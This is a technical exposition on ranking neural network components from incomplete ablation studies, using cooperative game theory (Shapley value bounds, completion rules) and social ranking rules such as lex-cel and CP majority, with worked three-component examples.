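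Assuming superadditivity narrows the bounds enough to rank components 1 and 2, but it puts them in the wrong order. Since v(2) + v(13) can't exceed v(123), and v(13) = v(123) = 10, v(2) must be 0. Similarly, v(3) must be 0, and v(1) can be at most 3. The Shapley difference then lies between −3 and −1.5, so component 1 ranks above component 2 in every superadditive extension. The real game isn't superadditive, because components 2 and 3 score 7 each on their own and only 7 together, but this can't be detected from the known values.

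Sometimes the known values do contradict an assumption. Černý, Bok and colleagues (2020), in *Positivity and convexity in incomplete cooperative games*, give an exact test for whether a positive extension exists. One looks for a weight y(S) for each known coalition, negative weights allowed, that meets two conditions:

- for every non-empty coalition T, the weights of the known coalitions that contain T add up to at least 0;
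- the weighted sum of the known values is negative.

If such weights exist, no positive extension exists. In the example, suppose the researcher has also run {2} and {3}. Weights of 1 for {2, 3} and −1 for each of {2} and {3} meet the first condition. The weighted sum is 7 − 7 − 7 = −7, so these three runs are enough to rule out a positive extension.

### Which assumptions suit an ablated network

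Superadditivity is a poor assumption for networks with backup components, though it is a natural one for firms that can cooperate or stay apart. Test scores also have a maximum, so if two separate halves of a network each earn more than half of the maximum score above the ablated baseline, the game can't be superadditive, and therefore can't be convex or positive either. Úradník, Sychrovský and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *Reducing Optimism Bias in Incomplete Cooperative Games* that SHAP, a widely used method that applies the Shapley value to input features, doesn't always produce superadditive games. They give an ensemble of uncorrelated models as an example where the property holds.

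Monotonicity is more plausible because it allows redundancy, but it can fail. A head can push the model towards a wrong answer, in which case removing it improves performance. Misleading replacement values can also make a partly ablated model do worse than a fully ablated one.

A weaker assumption is that switching a component on never lowers the score by more than some ε. In the worked example, this raises the upper limit of the Shapley difference from 2 to 2 + ε/2, for ε up to 3. The completed runs can show that the chosen ε is too small, but they can't prove that it is large enough. Without any such assumption, the only limits available are those of the performance measure, and some measures, such as the difference between two of the model's output scores, have no fixed limits.

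Even strong assumptions do little to narrow the Shapley value when the runs are few. Černý (2022), in *Approximations of solution concepts of cooperative games*, derives its range when we know only the value of the full coalition and of each player alone, as in a design that keeps one component at a time. Let Δ be v(N) minus the sum of the single-player values. Under convexity, the Shapley value could be any division of v(N) that gives each player at least its value alone, so one player might receive all of Δ. Under positivity, no player can receive more than half of Δ, because Δ then consists of surpluses that at least two players share equally.

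With three or more components, i is therefore guaranteed to rank above j only if v(i) exceeds v(j) by more than Δ under convexity, or by more than Δ/2 under positivity. A language model with only one head left usually performs very poorly, so Δ is close to v(N) and the order remains undetermined.

One can also report an average over the extensions. *1-convex extensions of partially defined cooperative games and the average value* (Bok and Černý, 2021) does this for 1-convex games, with the same small set of known coalitions. In a 1-convex game, if you subtract from v(N) the loss from removing each player outside a coalition S from the full coalition, at least v(S) remains. The set of 1-convex extensions is unbounded, so Bok and Černý take the centre of its corner points. This gives each player i the score v(i) + Δ/n. Every player gets the same share of Δ, so the ranking is the same as in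 the single-component runs.

### Three ways to fill in the missing values

Willson's value requires D to contain every coalition of any size it includes. Three other rules work when D is intersection-closed, meaning that for any two coalitions in D, the coalition of their common members is also in D. Pruning a network cumulatively, one component at a time, produces such a set because each coalition contains the next. Keeping only one component in each run also produces one, if the researcher runs the empty and full coalitions too. Removing a single component in each run does not, because the runs without head 5 and without head 8 share every other head, so D would also need the run without both. Adding every missing intersection would eventually require all $2^n$ coalitions.

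Each rule fills in the missing values and then takes the Shapley value of the completed game:

- The R-value sets the surplus of every missing coalition to 0.
- The IC-value gives a missing coalition the value of the smallest known coalition that contains it.
- The UD-value, or uniform-dividend value, which Černý introduced in 2025, first groups together all coalitions that have the same smallest known coalition around them. The known values fix the total surplus of each group, and the rule divides this total equally among the group's members.

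For example, suppose a researcher runs the fully ablated model once but keeps component 3 on in every other run. *Player-centered incomplete cooperative games* studies sets of evaluated coalitions like this one. In the three-component example, the known values are v(3) = 7, v(13) = 10, v(23) = 7 and v(123) = 10, and coalitions {1}, {2} and {1, 2} are missing.

| | True game | R-value | UD-value | IC-value |
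|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of {1} | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 10 |
| Value of {2} | 7 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Value of {1, 2} | 10 | 0 | 1.5 | 10 |
| Score of component 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 2.25 | 5.33 |
| Score of component 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 2.33 |
| Score of component 3 | 4 | 8.5 | 7.75 | 2.33 |

All three rules rank component 1 above component 2, although the true order is the reverse. With component 3 always on, component 2 never improves the score, so the R-value and the UD-value treat it as useless. The IC-value correctly fills in two of the three missing values, but its estimate for {1} is off by 10, enough to put component 1 first.

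Černý proves that if all surpluses are non-negative, the UD-value equals the average Shapley value over all positive extensions, with every extension equally likely. It is therefore a reasonable best guess for someone who assumes the game is positive and knows nothing else. The known values in the table are all consistent with positivity, but the true game isn't positive.

The axioms for these rules are close to Shapley's. The UD-value is the only rule for intersection-closed sets that satisfies efficiency, additivity, a null player condition, a symmetry condition, and a condition that missing values do not affect the scores. However, the null player and symmetry conditions apply only to games whose missing values follow the UD pattern. If they apply instead to games that follow the R or IC pattern, the same axioms characterise the R-value or the IC-value, respectively.

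A second characterisation allows D to vary. It requires a rule to agree with the Shapley value when every coalition's value is known, and to give two incomplete games the same scores if their completed versions are identical. Again, each of the three methods of completing the game leads to its own rule. These theorems establish which rule follows from each method, but they give no independent reason to choose one method over another.

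The rules do differ on an axiom called fairness, which requires that when the value of a coalition S becomes unknown, the scores of all members of S change by the same amount. In the complete game, a coalition that contains both i and j has no effect on their order. Under fairness, losing the run for that coalition doesn't change their estimated order either.

The R-value satisfies fairness. Černý shows that the UD-value doesn't, using a three-player game with known coalitions {1}, {1, 2} and {1, 2, 3}, where the full coalition has value 1 and the others have value 0. Players 1 and 2 each get about 0.21. If we delete the run with {1, 2}, player 1 gets 0.22 and player 2 gets 0.39. The IC-value also fails in this example, since players 1 and 2 both start at 0 and the deletion raises player 2 to 0.5.

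This is reasonable if surpluses are non-negative, because v(12) = 0 then implies v(2) = 0. The run is therefore evidence about player 2 on its own, and its result should affect the ranking. In a network where a pair of components can do worse than one of them alone, that inference is invalid and fairness is the better guide.

Černý also compared the three rules on games with three to six players, drawing each known value at random between 0 and 1. The R-value and the UD-value were usually the closest pair, and the IC-value usually came closest to giving every player an equal score. The comparison measured distances between scores, not changes in the ranking, and random values lack the structure of a real network.

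Intersection-closed sets of coalitions are also rare unless the researcher plans for them. Among the possible sets that contain the empty and full coalitions, they make up 14% for four players and 0.13% for five. Černý found none in a sample of two million sets for six players. The UD-value can still be unique for other sets, as it was for about 72% of that sample. It is never unique if the researcher hasn't run the full coalition.

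### Choosing the next coalition to run

A new run can replace an assumption, so it is useful to know which run would help most. Úradník and colleagues study this question for superadditive games in which we know the values of the empty coalition, the full coalition and each player alone. They calculate a lower and an upper bound on the value of every missing coalition S. The lower bound is the highest total value from splitting S into disjoint known coalitions. For the upper bound, they take the value of each known coalition that contains S and subtract the lower bound for its members outside S. The smallest result is the upper bound.

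Each player could hope for the extension that gives it the highest Shapley value. These hopes add up to more than v(N), and Úradník and colleagues call the excess the utopian gap:

$$G = \sum_{S \subseteq N} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|)!}{n!}\,\bigl(\text{upper bound of } v(S) - \text{lower bound of } v(S)\bigr)$$

Extra runs never increase the gap. It is zero only when a single extension remains, which in general requires knowing the value of every coalition.

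Although the gap G is about optimistic scores, it also measures uncertainty about the ranking. For t(n − t) pairs of components, a missing coalition of size t contains exactly one of the two. The coalition has weight (t − 1)!(n − t − 1)!/(n − 1)! in each of those pairs' Shapley differences, and multiplying this weight by the number of pairs gives n times the coalition's weight in G. If each missing value can vary separately between its bounds, the widths of the ranges of φ_i − φ_j therefore sum to exactly nG over all pairs. A run that shrinks G narrows the average pair's range by the same proportion. Some of that narrowing may be in pairs whose order is already certain, so someone who only wants a ranking should prioritize runs that affect undecided pairs.

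Úradník and colleagues assume that the person choosing the runs knows a probability distribution over possible games. Their offline methods fix a list of coalitions in advance, either by searching all possible lists or by greedily adding the coalition that most reduces the expected gap. Their online method uses reinforcement learning to pick each coalition based on the values seen so far. They compare these methods with random choice and with oracles that know the true game.

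One test used a factory with an owner and four identical workers, where a coalition produces one unit per worker if it includes the owner and nothing otherwise. Another used random convex games with five players. All the methods did considerably better than random choice, and the greedy ones did about as well as the exhaustive ones. Greedy choice isn't always optimal. In a four-player factory, it left a gap of 7/18 after four queries, while the best list of four queries left 1/3. The online method at first performed like the offline ones and later came close to the oracles.

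In the convex games, five queries removed about 99% of the gap. The methods tended to select coalitions with one player missing, which are the single ablations in an ablation study. When Úradník and colleagues instead queried all of these coalitions, the remaining gap was small and shrank as the number of players grew.

How strongly this supports single ablations depends on the assumptions. In a non-negative superadditive game, no coalition is worth more than a larger one that contains it. If removing any single player destroys most of the value, all the smaller coalitions must have low values too. But in a network with backups, removing one component often has almost no effect. Under monotonicity alone, single ablations then bound the smaller coalitions only at nearly the full score, which we could have guessed from the intact model.

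The search methods also don't scale to real networks. The exhaustive offline search took about 60 hours for twelve queries with five players, and Úradník and colleagues estimate that running all the steps with six players would take over 100 years. The greedy search needs much less computation, but it still has to consider every missing coalition before each query, which is impossible for the $2^{144}$ coalitions of heads in GPT-2 small.

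### Necessary winners

Researchers who trust only the order of the coalitions can use a similar approach. Ravier, Konieczny and colleagues (2023), in *Social ranking*, assume that a complete ranking of the coalitions exists but we know only fragments of it. They call an individual (here, a component) a possible winner if it comes first under at least one way of completing the ranking, and a necessary winner if it comes first under all of them. They apply these definitions to lex-cel, a rule that favours components found in the best coalitions and uses worse coalitions only to break ties.

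A single missing run can leave no necessary winner. In the three-component example, the best coalitions are {1, 2, 3}, {1, 2} and {1, 3}, each with a value of 10. Component 1 wins because it is in all three. If v(23) is missing, it could also be 10, and every component would then be in three of the best coalitions. The next-best coalitions would be {2} and {3}, so components 2 and 3 would tie for first place. All three components are therefore possible winners, and none is a necessary winner.

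Ravier and colleagues propose two ways to find the lex-cel winner by asking someone to compare coalitions. The reconstruction method compares the top coalitions of the known fragments to find the best coalition overall, then the next best, and so on until lex-cel has a clear winner. The prospecting method picks the two individuals that seem most likely to win and asks only about coalitions that could decide between them.

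In the experiments in *Winners in social ranking under incomplete knowledge*, the prospecting method needed fewer questions than reconstruction, or about as many, when there were few individuals. With eight or more individuals, a version of reconstruction that chose its comparisons at random seemed to do best. Only prospecting could detect when no question was necessary. Question counts don't translate directly into ablation runs, because measuring one coalition shows how it compares with every coalition already measured.

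Ravier and colleagues also tested how well social ranking rules work when they ignore the missing coalitions. In *From order lifting to social ranking*, they started with a known ranking of four or eight items and used it to rank all sets of items, for instance by comparing the worst item in each set and then the best. They deleted some of the sets and tried to recover the original ranking from the rest.

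They prove that CP majority never puts a worse item above a better one in this setting, whichever sets are missing, although it may tie them. Lex-cel can return the original ranking in reverse. But when few sets were left, CP majority produced so many ties that lex-cel came closer to the full ranking on average. Using CP majority and breaking its ties with lex-cel worked better than either rule alone.

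The number of sets needed to recover the exact order of the items depended heavily on how the sets were ranked. With eight items, 20% of the sets were enough in over half of the runs when a set's rank depended on the sum of its items' points. When it depended only on the set's best and worst items, no rule recovered the exact order from fewer than 60% of the sets.

The guarantee for CP majority holds because the test leaves out interactions between items. Replacing an item with a better one therefore never makes a set worse, so no CP comparison favours the worse item. In the three-component example, however, components 1 and 2 are each ahead in one of their two CP comparisons. If either comparison is missing, CP majority picks the winner of the other, even though the two together would cancel out.

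## Ranking components from an ordering of the evaluated coalitions

Lex-cel and CP majority belong to the theory of social ranking, which ranks individuals using a ranking of the groups they form. A coalitional ranking lists the evaluated coalitions from best to worst, with ties allowed. It records whether one ablated model outperforms another, but not by how much. A social ranking solution is a rule that uses this ranking to compare every pair of components.

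### Why drop the margins

Margins depend on the performance measure. Suppose a researcher tests a three-component model on one prompt and measures the probability of the correct answer. Component 1 alone gives 0.02 and component 2 alone gives 0.01. With component 3 also intact, component 1 gives 0.6 and component 2 gives 0.8. The CP differences (component 1 minus component 2) are +0.01 and −0.2, so the Shapley and Banzhaf values both rank component 2 higher. If the researcher uses the log-probability instead, the differences become +0.69 and −0.29, and component 1 ranks higher. Both measures put the coalitions in the same order, because a higher probability always has a higher logarithm, so a rule that uses only the order gives the same ranking under both.

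This agreement is guaranteed only for a single prompt. Over many prompts, average log-probability can order two coalitions differently from average probability, because average log-probability depends heavily on the prompts where the correct answer is very unlikely. Accuracy records only whether the model's answer was correct, so it often gives the same score to coalitions that log-probability separates. Before relying on the order, a researcher should check how far the measures agree on it.

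The drawback of dropping the margins is that if a component wins one CP comparison by a lot and narrowly loses another, some rules will treat the result as a tie.

### The first social rankings

Moretti (2015) used the Italian election of February 2013 to introduce the problem in *An axiomatic approach to social ranking under coalitional power relations*. No party won a majority in the Senate, and there was no clear way to put a number on each party's power, but one could still compare the strength of possible alliances.

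Moretti's first axiom, dominance, amounts to the sorted-value test for the Banzhaf value. It requires i to rank at least as high as j if i's Banzhaf value is at least as high as j's under every v that keeps the coalitions in the same order.

Neither component 1 nor component 2 passes this test in the three-component example. Moretti's second axiom settles such pairs by counting, for each coalition T, how many coalitions at least as strong as T contain i and how many contain j. The component with the higher total over all T ranks higher. The result is the Banzhaf ranking of a game in which each coalition's value is the number of coalitions that it equals or beats. In the example, the three coalitions with a score of 10 get 8, the three with a score of 7 get 5, and {1} and the empty coalition get 2. Component 1 is 3 behind component 2 in one CP comparison and 3 ahead in the other, so they tie.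 A drawback of this solution is that adding runs to D can change the order of two components even when each added run contains both or neither, because the new runs can fall between two coalitions and widen the gap between their values.

Moretti and Öztürk (2017), in *Some Axiomatic and Algorithmic Perspectives on the Social Ranking Problem*, asked which axioms a solution can satisfy together. They used a simpler form of dominance, in which i ranks at least as high as j if it does at least as well in every CP comparison, and strictly higher if it also wins at least one. Their symmetry axiom is stronger than Shapley's and implies that i and j tie if they win the same number of CP comparisons at each coalition size.

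With four or more components, no solution that always produces a ranking satisfies both axioms. In a four-component counterexample, all single components tie and all coalitions of three or more tie. The pairs rank from best to worst as follows: {1, 3}, {2, 3}, {1, 2}, {1, 4} tied with {2, 4}, and {3, 4}. Components 1 and 3 each win one comparison against the other, so they must tie, and so must 2 and 3 for the same reason. A ranking would then have to tie 1 and 2 as well, but dominance puts 1 above 2 because {1, 3} ranks above {2, 3} and component 1 never does worse than component 2.

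A second theorem applies to designs that use a single coalition size. Suppose a solution always produces a ranking, satisfies symmetry, and orders i and j using only their CP comparisons. If i and j each win at least one comparison at one size and tie at every other size, the solution must rank them equally. In an earlier version, *Ordinal power relations and social rankings*, Moretti and Öztürk suggest applying this to committees of a fixed size by treating i and j as tied at all the sizes that never occur.

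This would be drastic for ablation. If a researcher ran only coalitions with half the heads intact, a head that won 999 of its 1,000 comparisons with another head would still tie with it. Single ablations avoid this because they provide only one comparison per pair of heads.

### Five rules

Bernardi, Lucchetti and Moretti introduced lex-cel. To apply it:

1. Group the evaluated coalitions into classes of equal value, from best to worst.
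2. For each component, count the coalitions in each class that contain it.
3. Compare two components' counts in the best class. The higher count wins. If the counts are equal, go to the next class, and so on. If they are equal in every class, the components tie.

Coalitions that contain both i and j add one to both counts, so only those that contain exactly one of them matter. Lex-cel therefore compares the best coalition that has i without j to the best one that has j without i. Whichever of i and j is in the higher-valued coalition ranks higher, regardless of the worse coalitions. The number of coalitions matters only if the two best coalitions tie.

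The L(1) solution also takes coalition size into account. Within each class, it first compares how many one-member coalitions contain each component, then how many two-member coalitions, and so on, before moving to the next class. *Desirability and social rankings* justifies this on the grounds that small coalitions are more likely to form. That reason doesn't apply to ablated models, which don't form by themselves, but a small coalition with a high score is still stronger evidence about each of its members than a large one with the same score.

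Plurality uses only the best class of coalitions. Suzuki, Aleandri and Moretti (2025), in *Mill's canons meet social ranking*, define it as the rule that picks whoever appears most often in that class, though the same counts can also rank everyone. They connect the rule to John Stuart Mill's method of agreement, which says that if all instances of a phenomenon have only one circumstance in common, that circumstance is its cause (or its effect). In their example, firms 1 and 2 together release enough chemicals to kill the fish in a river, and so do firms 1 and 3, but firms 2 and 3 do not. Firm 1 is the only firm present in every lethal combination.

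Ceteris paribus (CP) majority treats coalitions as voters. To compare components i and j, each coalition S that contains neither votes for i if S ∪ {i} ranks above S ∪ {j}, and for j if the reverse is true. The component with more votes wins. *Ceteris Paribus Majority for Social Ranking* (Haret, Khani et al., 2018) also defines the rule for incomplete rankings, where S has no vote if S ∪ {i} or S ∪ {j} is missing.

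The ordinal Banzhaf index, from *An Ordinal Banzhaf Index for Social Ranking* (Khani, Moretti and Öztürk, 2019), is closer to the original Banzhaf value. It counts the coalitions that improve when i joins and subtracts those that get worse. Khani and colleagues show that it can contradict the Banzhaf value for every v consistent with the ordering. If the coalitions rank, from best to worst, {1, 2, 3}, {1, 2}, {1}, {2, 3}, {3}, {1, 3}, {2}, ∅, every v with this order gives player 1 a higher Banzhaf value than player 2. But the ordinal index ranks player 2 higher, because adding player 2 always improves a coalition, while adding player 1 to {3} makes it worse.

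Another weakness of the ordinal index for ablation is that it can separate components only if some of them are sometimes useless or harmful. If switching on any component always improves the model, even slightly, every component scores $2^{n-1}$ and they all tie.

### The three-component example

In the example, three coalitions score 10, three score 7, and {1} scores 0, as does the empty coalition. Lex-cel uses these counts:

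| Component | Coalitions scoring 10 | Coalitions scoring 7 | Coalitions scoring 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Component 1 wins in the first column, so lex-cel ranks it first, while the Shapley value ranks it last. Component 1's score of 0 on its own doesn't affect the lex-cel ranking, because the comparison ends before reaching the column for that score. Plurality uses only the first column and gives the same ranking as lex-cel.

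Under CP majority, components 1 and 2 tie with one vote each, as do components 1 and 3. Components 2 and 3 tie in both of their comparisons, so all three rank equally.

Now suppose the researcher has run only the two-component coalitions, each of which ablates one component of the model. Coalitions {1, 2} and {1, 3} score 10, and {2, 3} scores 7. Component 1 appears in both of the best coalitions and the other components appear in one each, so lex-cel and plurality still rank component 1 first. CP majority now also ranks it first, because the only comparison that favoured component 2 is missing.

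| Rule | All coalitions | Two-component coalitions only |
|---|---|---|
| Lex-cel, L(1), plurality | 1, then 2 and 3 tied | 1, then 2 and 3 tied |
| CP majority | all tied | 1, then 2 and 3 tied |
| Ordinal Banzhaf | 1, then 2 and 3 tied | no information |
| Shapley, Banzhaf | 2 and 3 tied, then 1 | undetermined |

The ordinal Banzhaf index needs the value of a coalition both with and without a component, and the last column contains no such pair. Adding the intact model's score would be enough to put component 1 first.

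The lex-cel ranking stays the same when coalitions are missing in this example, but it depends on what counts as a tie. If the researcher records only whether a model scores at least 7, six coalitions pass. Component 1 is in three of them and components 2 and 3 are in four each, so the lex-cel ranking reverses. Plurality has a different problem when the measure is very fine. If no two coalitions tie and the intact model is the best, it is the only coalition in the top class, so every component ties.

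### Cycles in CP majority

CP majority may fail to produce a ranking at all. Suppose a researcher has run six coalitions of a model with components a, b, c, d and e, with these results:

- {a} scores above {b}.
- {b, d} scores above {c, d}.
- {c, e} scores above {a, e}.

Each pair among a, b and c has one CP comparison. CP majority ranks a over b, b over c, and c over a.

Missing coalitions make cycles easy to produce, but Moretti and Öztürk give a four-player example of a cycle with no relevant coalition missing. From best to worst, the single players rank 2, 1, 3, and the pairs rank {2, 3}, {1, 3}, {1, 2}, {1, 4}, {3, 4}, {2, 4}. The coalitions of three tie. Player 1 beats 3, 3 beats 2, and 2 beats 1, each by two votes to one. Single ablations alone can't produce a cycle, because each component is then ranked by a single number, the score without it.

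Haret and colleagues look for conditions that rule cycles out. They adapt single-peakedness, a condition from voting theory in which the candidates stand on a line and no voter puts the middle one of any three last. A coalitional ranking without ties is socially single-peaked if one can place the components on a line so that, for any i, j and k in that order and any S that contains none of them:

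- S ∪ {j} is not the worst of S ∪ {i}, S ∪ {j} and S ∪ {k};
- S ∪ {i, k} is not the best of S ∪ {i, j}, S ∪ {i, k} and S ∪ {j, k}.

Under this condition, CP majority has no cycles. The condition holds, for example, if each component adds a fixed amount to the score, but then single ablations would already give the right order.

However, the guarantee needs the complete ranking. Suppose the five components lie on a line in the order d, b, a, c, e. Pairs rank higher the closer their members are on the line, and single components rank in the order a, b, c, d, e. Larger coalitions of the same size rank by the sum of their members' positions, and any remaining ties are broken arbitrarily. This ranking is socially single-peaked, but it contains all three results of the cycle: {a} is above {b}, {b, d} is above {c, d} because b is closer to d, and {c, e} is above {a, e} because c is closer to e.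 A researcher who ran only those six coalitions would therefore find a cycle that disappears when all 32 are run.

Haret and colleagues also argue that a rule should depend on why coalitions are missing. A manager may never have put certain people in a team together, which is no evidence about how good they are. But if they refuse to work together, the missing team may count against them. Two teams may also both exist but be hard to compare, perhaps because one is better at research and the other at teaching. Most missing ablation runs are just unmeasured, so they shouldn't count against any component. Ablation coalitions can also be hard to compare, when one has higher accuracy and the other has higher log-probability.

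Informative CP majority is a rule proposed for problems whose structure rules out some coalitions. The ignorance of a coalition S is the number of components outside S that S cannot compare with any other. The rule counts the votes of the coalitions with the lowest ignorance first and uses the rest only to break ties.

In their example with five researchers, researchers 1 and 5 have one vote each. The vote for 5 comes from {2, 3, 4}, and everyone outside that coalition can be compared by adding them to it. The vote for 1 comes from {3}, where researcher 4 can't be ranked because nobody observed the team {3, 4}. Researcher 5 therefore wins. The rule can't remove the cycle among a, b and c, where each pair has only one vote. Scores would prevent cycles, and Ruellé, Moretti and Öztürk study a Borda-type score based on the same comparisons.

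### When single ablations determine lex-cel

Gourvès and colleagues state a shortcut that gives the lex-cel ranking over all $2^n$ coalitions without as many runs as the Shapley value requires. If v is monotone and the n coalitions with one component missing all have different values, lex-cel ranks the components by how much damage removing each one does, so running those n coalitions is enough.

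To prove this, take two components i and j, and suppose that removing i does more damage:

$$v(N \setminus \{i\}) < v(N \setminus \{j\})$$

Any coalition that contains j but not i is a subset of N ∖ {i}, so by monotonicity its value is at most v(N ∖ {i}). The coalition N ∖ {j} contains i but not j, and its value is higher than v(N ∖ {i}). So the best coalition with i but not j has a higher value than every coalition with j but not i, and lex-cel ranks i above j. Since all the single-ablation values differ, this argument ranks every pair.

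GPT-2 small has 144 heads, so 144 runs would be enough. The proof also works for any evaluated set that includes all the single ablations, because for every other coalition it uses only the upper limit that monotonicity sets on the value. So under the two conditions, adding runs never changes the lex-cel ranking.

This stability comes from ignoring almost everything further runs could reveal, including whether one component can stand in for another. Suppose heads i and j can replace each other. Removing i alone lowers the score by 0.0005, removing j alone lowers it by 0.0004, and removing both lowers it by 0.9. A third head, k, always adds 0.001. Lex-cel ranks k first even when all eight coalitions have been measured, although the Shapley values are about 0.45 each for i and j and 0.001 for k.

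Ablation data can violate both conditions. Ties are unavoidable when the measure is coarse. Accuracy on 100 questions has only 101 possible values, so removing each of 144 heads in turn must produce some equal scores, and every head whose removal changes no answer shares the intact model's score. Lex-cel then has to use smaller coalitions to separate the tied heads.

This can help when components back each other up. Suppose the score is 1 if i or j is intact and 0 otherwise, and k does nothing. Ablating any one component leaves the score at 1. But i and j are each in four of the six best coalitions, and k is in only three, so lex-cel ranks k last. The extra runs do matter here. Rounding small differences to zero would also have improved the ranking in the previous example.

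Monotonicity fails if some component h is harmful. Suppose removing i lowers the score to 0.6 and removing j lowers it to 0.7, so single ablations rank i above j. If h is also removed, the model might score 0.8 without i and 0.75 without j. If these are the best scores without i and without j, lex-cel on all coalitions ranks j above i. Noise from a small test set can have the same effect.

### Monotone rankings with ties

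Fritz and Moretti (2026), in *Lexicographic Social Ranking on Monotonic Coalitional Rankings*, ask whether lex-cel and L(1) become equivalent when coalitional rankings must be monotone but may contain ties. Monotonicity is a strong restriction, since with four players only about 1.7 billion of the 5.3 × 10¹⁵ possible rankings are monotone.

L(1) and lex-cel can rank the same two players in opposite orders, as an example with five players shows. The best class contains the full coalition, every coalition of four, six of the ten coalitions of three, and one pair, {1, 3}. Players 1 and 2 each appear in nine of these coalitions. L(1) ranks player 1 higher because the pair includes player 1 but not player 2. Lex-cel treats the equal counts as a tie, so it moves to the second class, which contains only {2, 3}, and ranks player 2 higher.

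They then generated 5,000 random monotone rankings for each combination of class sizes, with five and six players and up to three classes. The two rules disagreed on fewer than 10% of pairs, including pairs that were tied only under lex-cel. Disagreement was more common with six players than with five. With four or fewer players, the rules always agreed. They also agree whenever no two coalitions tie, because each class then has only one coalition, so there are no coalition sizes to compare within a class. The choice between lex-cel and L(1) therefore matters for a coarse measure such as accuracy, but hardly at all for log-probability.

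Fritz and Moretti also prove formulas for the counts that both rules use. Under monotonicity, one doesn't have to list every coalition that reaches a given score. It is enough to know the minimal ones, which would fall below that score if they lost any member. All the others contain at least one of these. Take any non-empty group L of the minimal coalitions for the best score. Let |L| be the number of coalitions in the group, and let $u_i(L)$ be the number of components that belong to at least one of them, counting i as well if it belongs to none. The number of best coalitions that contain i is then

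$$\sum_{L} (-1)^{|L|+1}\, 2^{n-u_i(L)}$$

Each power of 2 counts the coalitions that contain i and all the minimal coalitions in L. The alternating signs correct for counting some coalitions more than once. For a lower class, the same formula counts the coalitions at or above its score, and subtracting those in better classes gives the number in that class.

In the three-component example, the minimal coalitions for a score of 10 are {1, 2} and {1, 3}. Component 1 gets 2 + 2 − 1 = 3 and component 2 gets 2 + 1 − 1 = 2, as in the table of counts. To compare two components, we can skip every L whose combined members include both components or neither.

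The formula is efficient only if there are few minimal coalitions. Ten components can have up to 252 minimal coalitions, which gives the sum about 7 × 10⁷⁵ terms, while counting directly involves only 1,024 coalitions. Fritz and Moretti acknowledge that the worst-case complexity remains exponential.

The sum takes much less computation when there are few minimal coalitions. If only three minimal sets of heads in GPT-2 small reached the best score, the sum would have seven terms for each head. But the researcher would have to be sure that there were only three, because a fourth that nobody had run could change the counts and the ranking.

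## Consistency axioms when evaluated sets are combined

A researcher may rank components using one batch of measured coalitions, then run a second batch or pool results with another team. If both batches rank head 5 above head 8, it would be awkward for the pooled runs to rank head 8 above head 5. The consistency axiom rules this out. Suzuki and Horita (2024), in *Consistent social ranking solutions*, took the axiom from voting theory and applied it to social rankings in which the set of evaluated coalitions can change.

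### Many ways to pool two batches

Take two evaluated sets with no coalition in common, and two components i and j that both appear in each. Consistency has two parts:

- If i ranks at least as high as j in both batches, it must rank at least as high in the pooled ranking.
- If i also ranks strictly higher in one of the batches, it must rank strictly higher in the pooled ranking.

In an election, the same axiom requires that if one candidate ranks above another in each of two districts, that candidate also ranks higher when the districts' ballots are combined. Ballots can be pooled by adding up the number of each kind, but coalitional rankings are harder to pool because neither batch shows how its coalitions compare with those in the other.

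Suzuki and Horita give an example with five professors, of whom 1, 3 and 5 are young. Among the teams of young professors, {3, 5} ranks above {1}, {3} and {1, 5}, which tie. Among the teams with a senior member, {1, 2} ranks above {2} and {2, 3, 4}, which tie. In the pooled ranking, the young teams could all come first or all come last, or the best team of each kind could tie for first and the others tie for last. These are three of the 13 possible pooled rankings. Two rankings with ten classes each can be combined in 8,097,453 ways.

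In an ablation study with one performance measure, the measured scores determine the correct pooled ranking. But the researcher doesn't know in advance how the next batch of ablations will score relative to the first, so consistency has to hold for every possible pooled ranking.

Most ablation batches include the intact model, which violates the condition that the batches have no coalition in common. For lex-cel, the intact model can be dropped from one batch without changing the ranking. It contains every component, so dropping it lowers every component's count in its class by one. Suzuki and Horita leave other overlaps for future research.

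### The 2024 theorem

Lex-cel satisfies consistency because pooling never splits a class or reverses the order of two classes from the same batch. A component's count in a pooled class is the sum of its counts in the classes that were joined. In each batch, the first class in which components i and j have different counts decides their order. In the pooled ranking, the higher of these two classes decides the order, and if they are joined into one class, the two differences in count are added. So if i was ahead of j in both batches, it stays ahead in the pooled ranking.

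The same reasoning applies to dual lex-cel, which compares components from the worst class up. The component that appears less often in the worst class ranks higher, and the next-worst class breaks ties.

Suzuki and Horita prove that lex-cel and its dual are the only rules that satisfy consistency together with three other axioms:

- Neutrality: the names of the components don't matter. If we renumber the heads, the ranking changes only by the same renumbering.
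- Weak coalitional anonymity: the order of i and j depends on where the coalitions containing them rank, not on which other components those coalitions contain. If {i, 3} and {i, 4, 5, 6} swap places in the ranking, nothing changes for i and j.
- Complete dominance: if every evaluated coalition with i but not j ranks above every one with j but not i, and there is at least one of each, then i ranks above j.

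Complete dominance is a very weak requirement. Suppose the coalitions rank {1, 3}, {2, 3}, {1}, {2} from best to worst. Component 1 wins both CP comparisons with component 2, but complete dominance doesn't apply, because {1} ranks below {2, 3}.

Weak coalitional anonymity is the questionable axiom for ablation because it gives a head the same credit for a score of 0.8 whether one other head was intact or 142 were. It also excludes any rule that relies on CP comparisons, since these hold the other components fixed.

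The proof relies on a tiny evaluated set in which {1, 2} scores above {1}. Component 1 appears once more than component 2, and that extra appearance is in the worse coalition. The rule has to treat it as good, bad or irrelevant.

It can't be irrelevant. Suppose the rule ties components 1 and 2 here. By weak coalitional anonymity, they also tie if {1, 2, 3} scores above {1}, and by neutrality they tie if {1, 2, 3} scores above {2}. Suppose we pool the batch {1, 2}, {1} with the batch {1, 2, 3}, {2}, where {1, 2} ties with {1, 2, 3} and {1} scores above {2}. Consistency requires a tie between components 1 and 2. But we can also divide the same four coalitions into a batch with {1, 2} and {1, 2, 3} and a batch with {1} and {2}. The components tie in the first by neutrality, and component 1 is ahead in the second by complete dominance. Consistency then puts component 1 ahead in the pooled ranking,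 which contradicts the tie.

If the extra appearance is good, the rule must be lex-cel. The first three axioms imply that we can remove the coalitions that contain both i and j, then pairs of coalitions in the same class where one contains only i and the other only j. If no coalition with i or j is left, the two components tie. Otherwise one of them, say i, is in the best remaining coalition. Complete dominance ranks i first in the batch made up of that coalition and all of j's remaining coalitions. The other batch contains only extra appearances of i, which are good, so i ranks above j when the batches are combined, as it does under lex-cel. If the extra appearance is bad, the same argument from the bottom up gives dual lex-cel.

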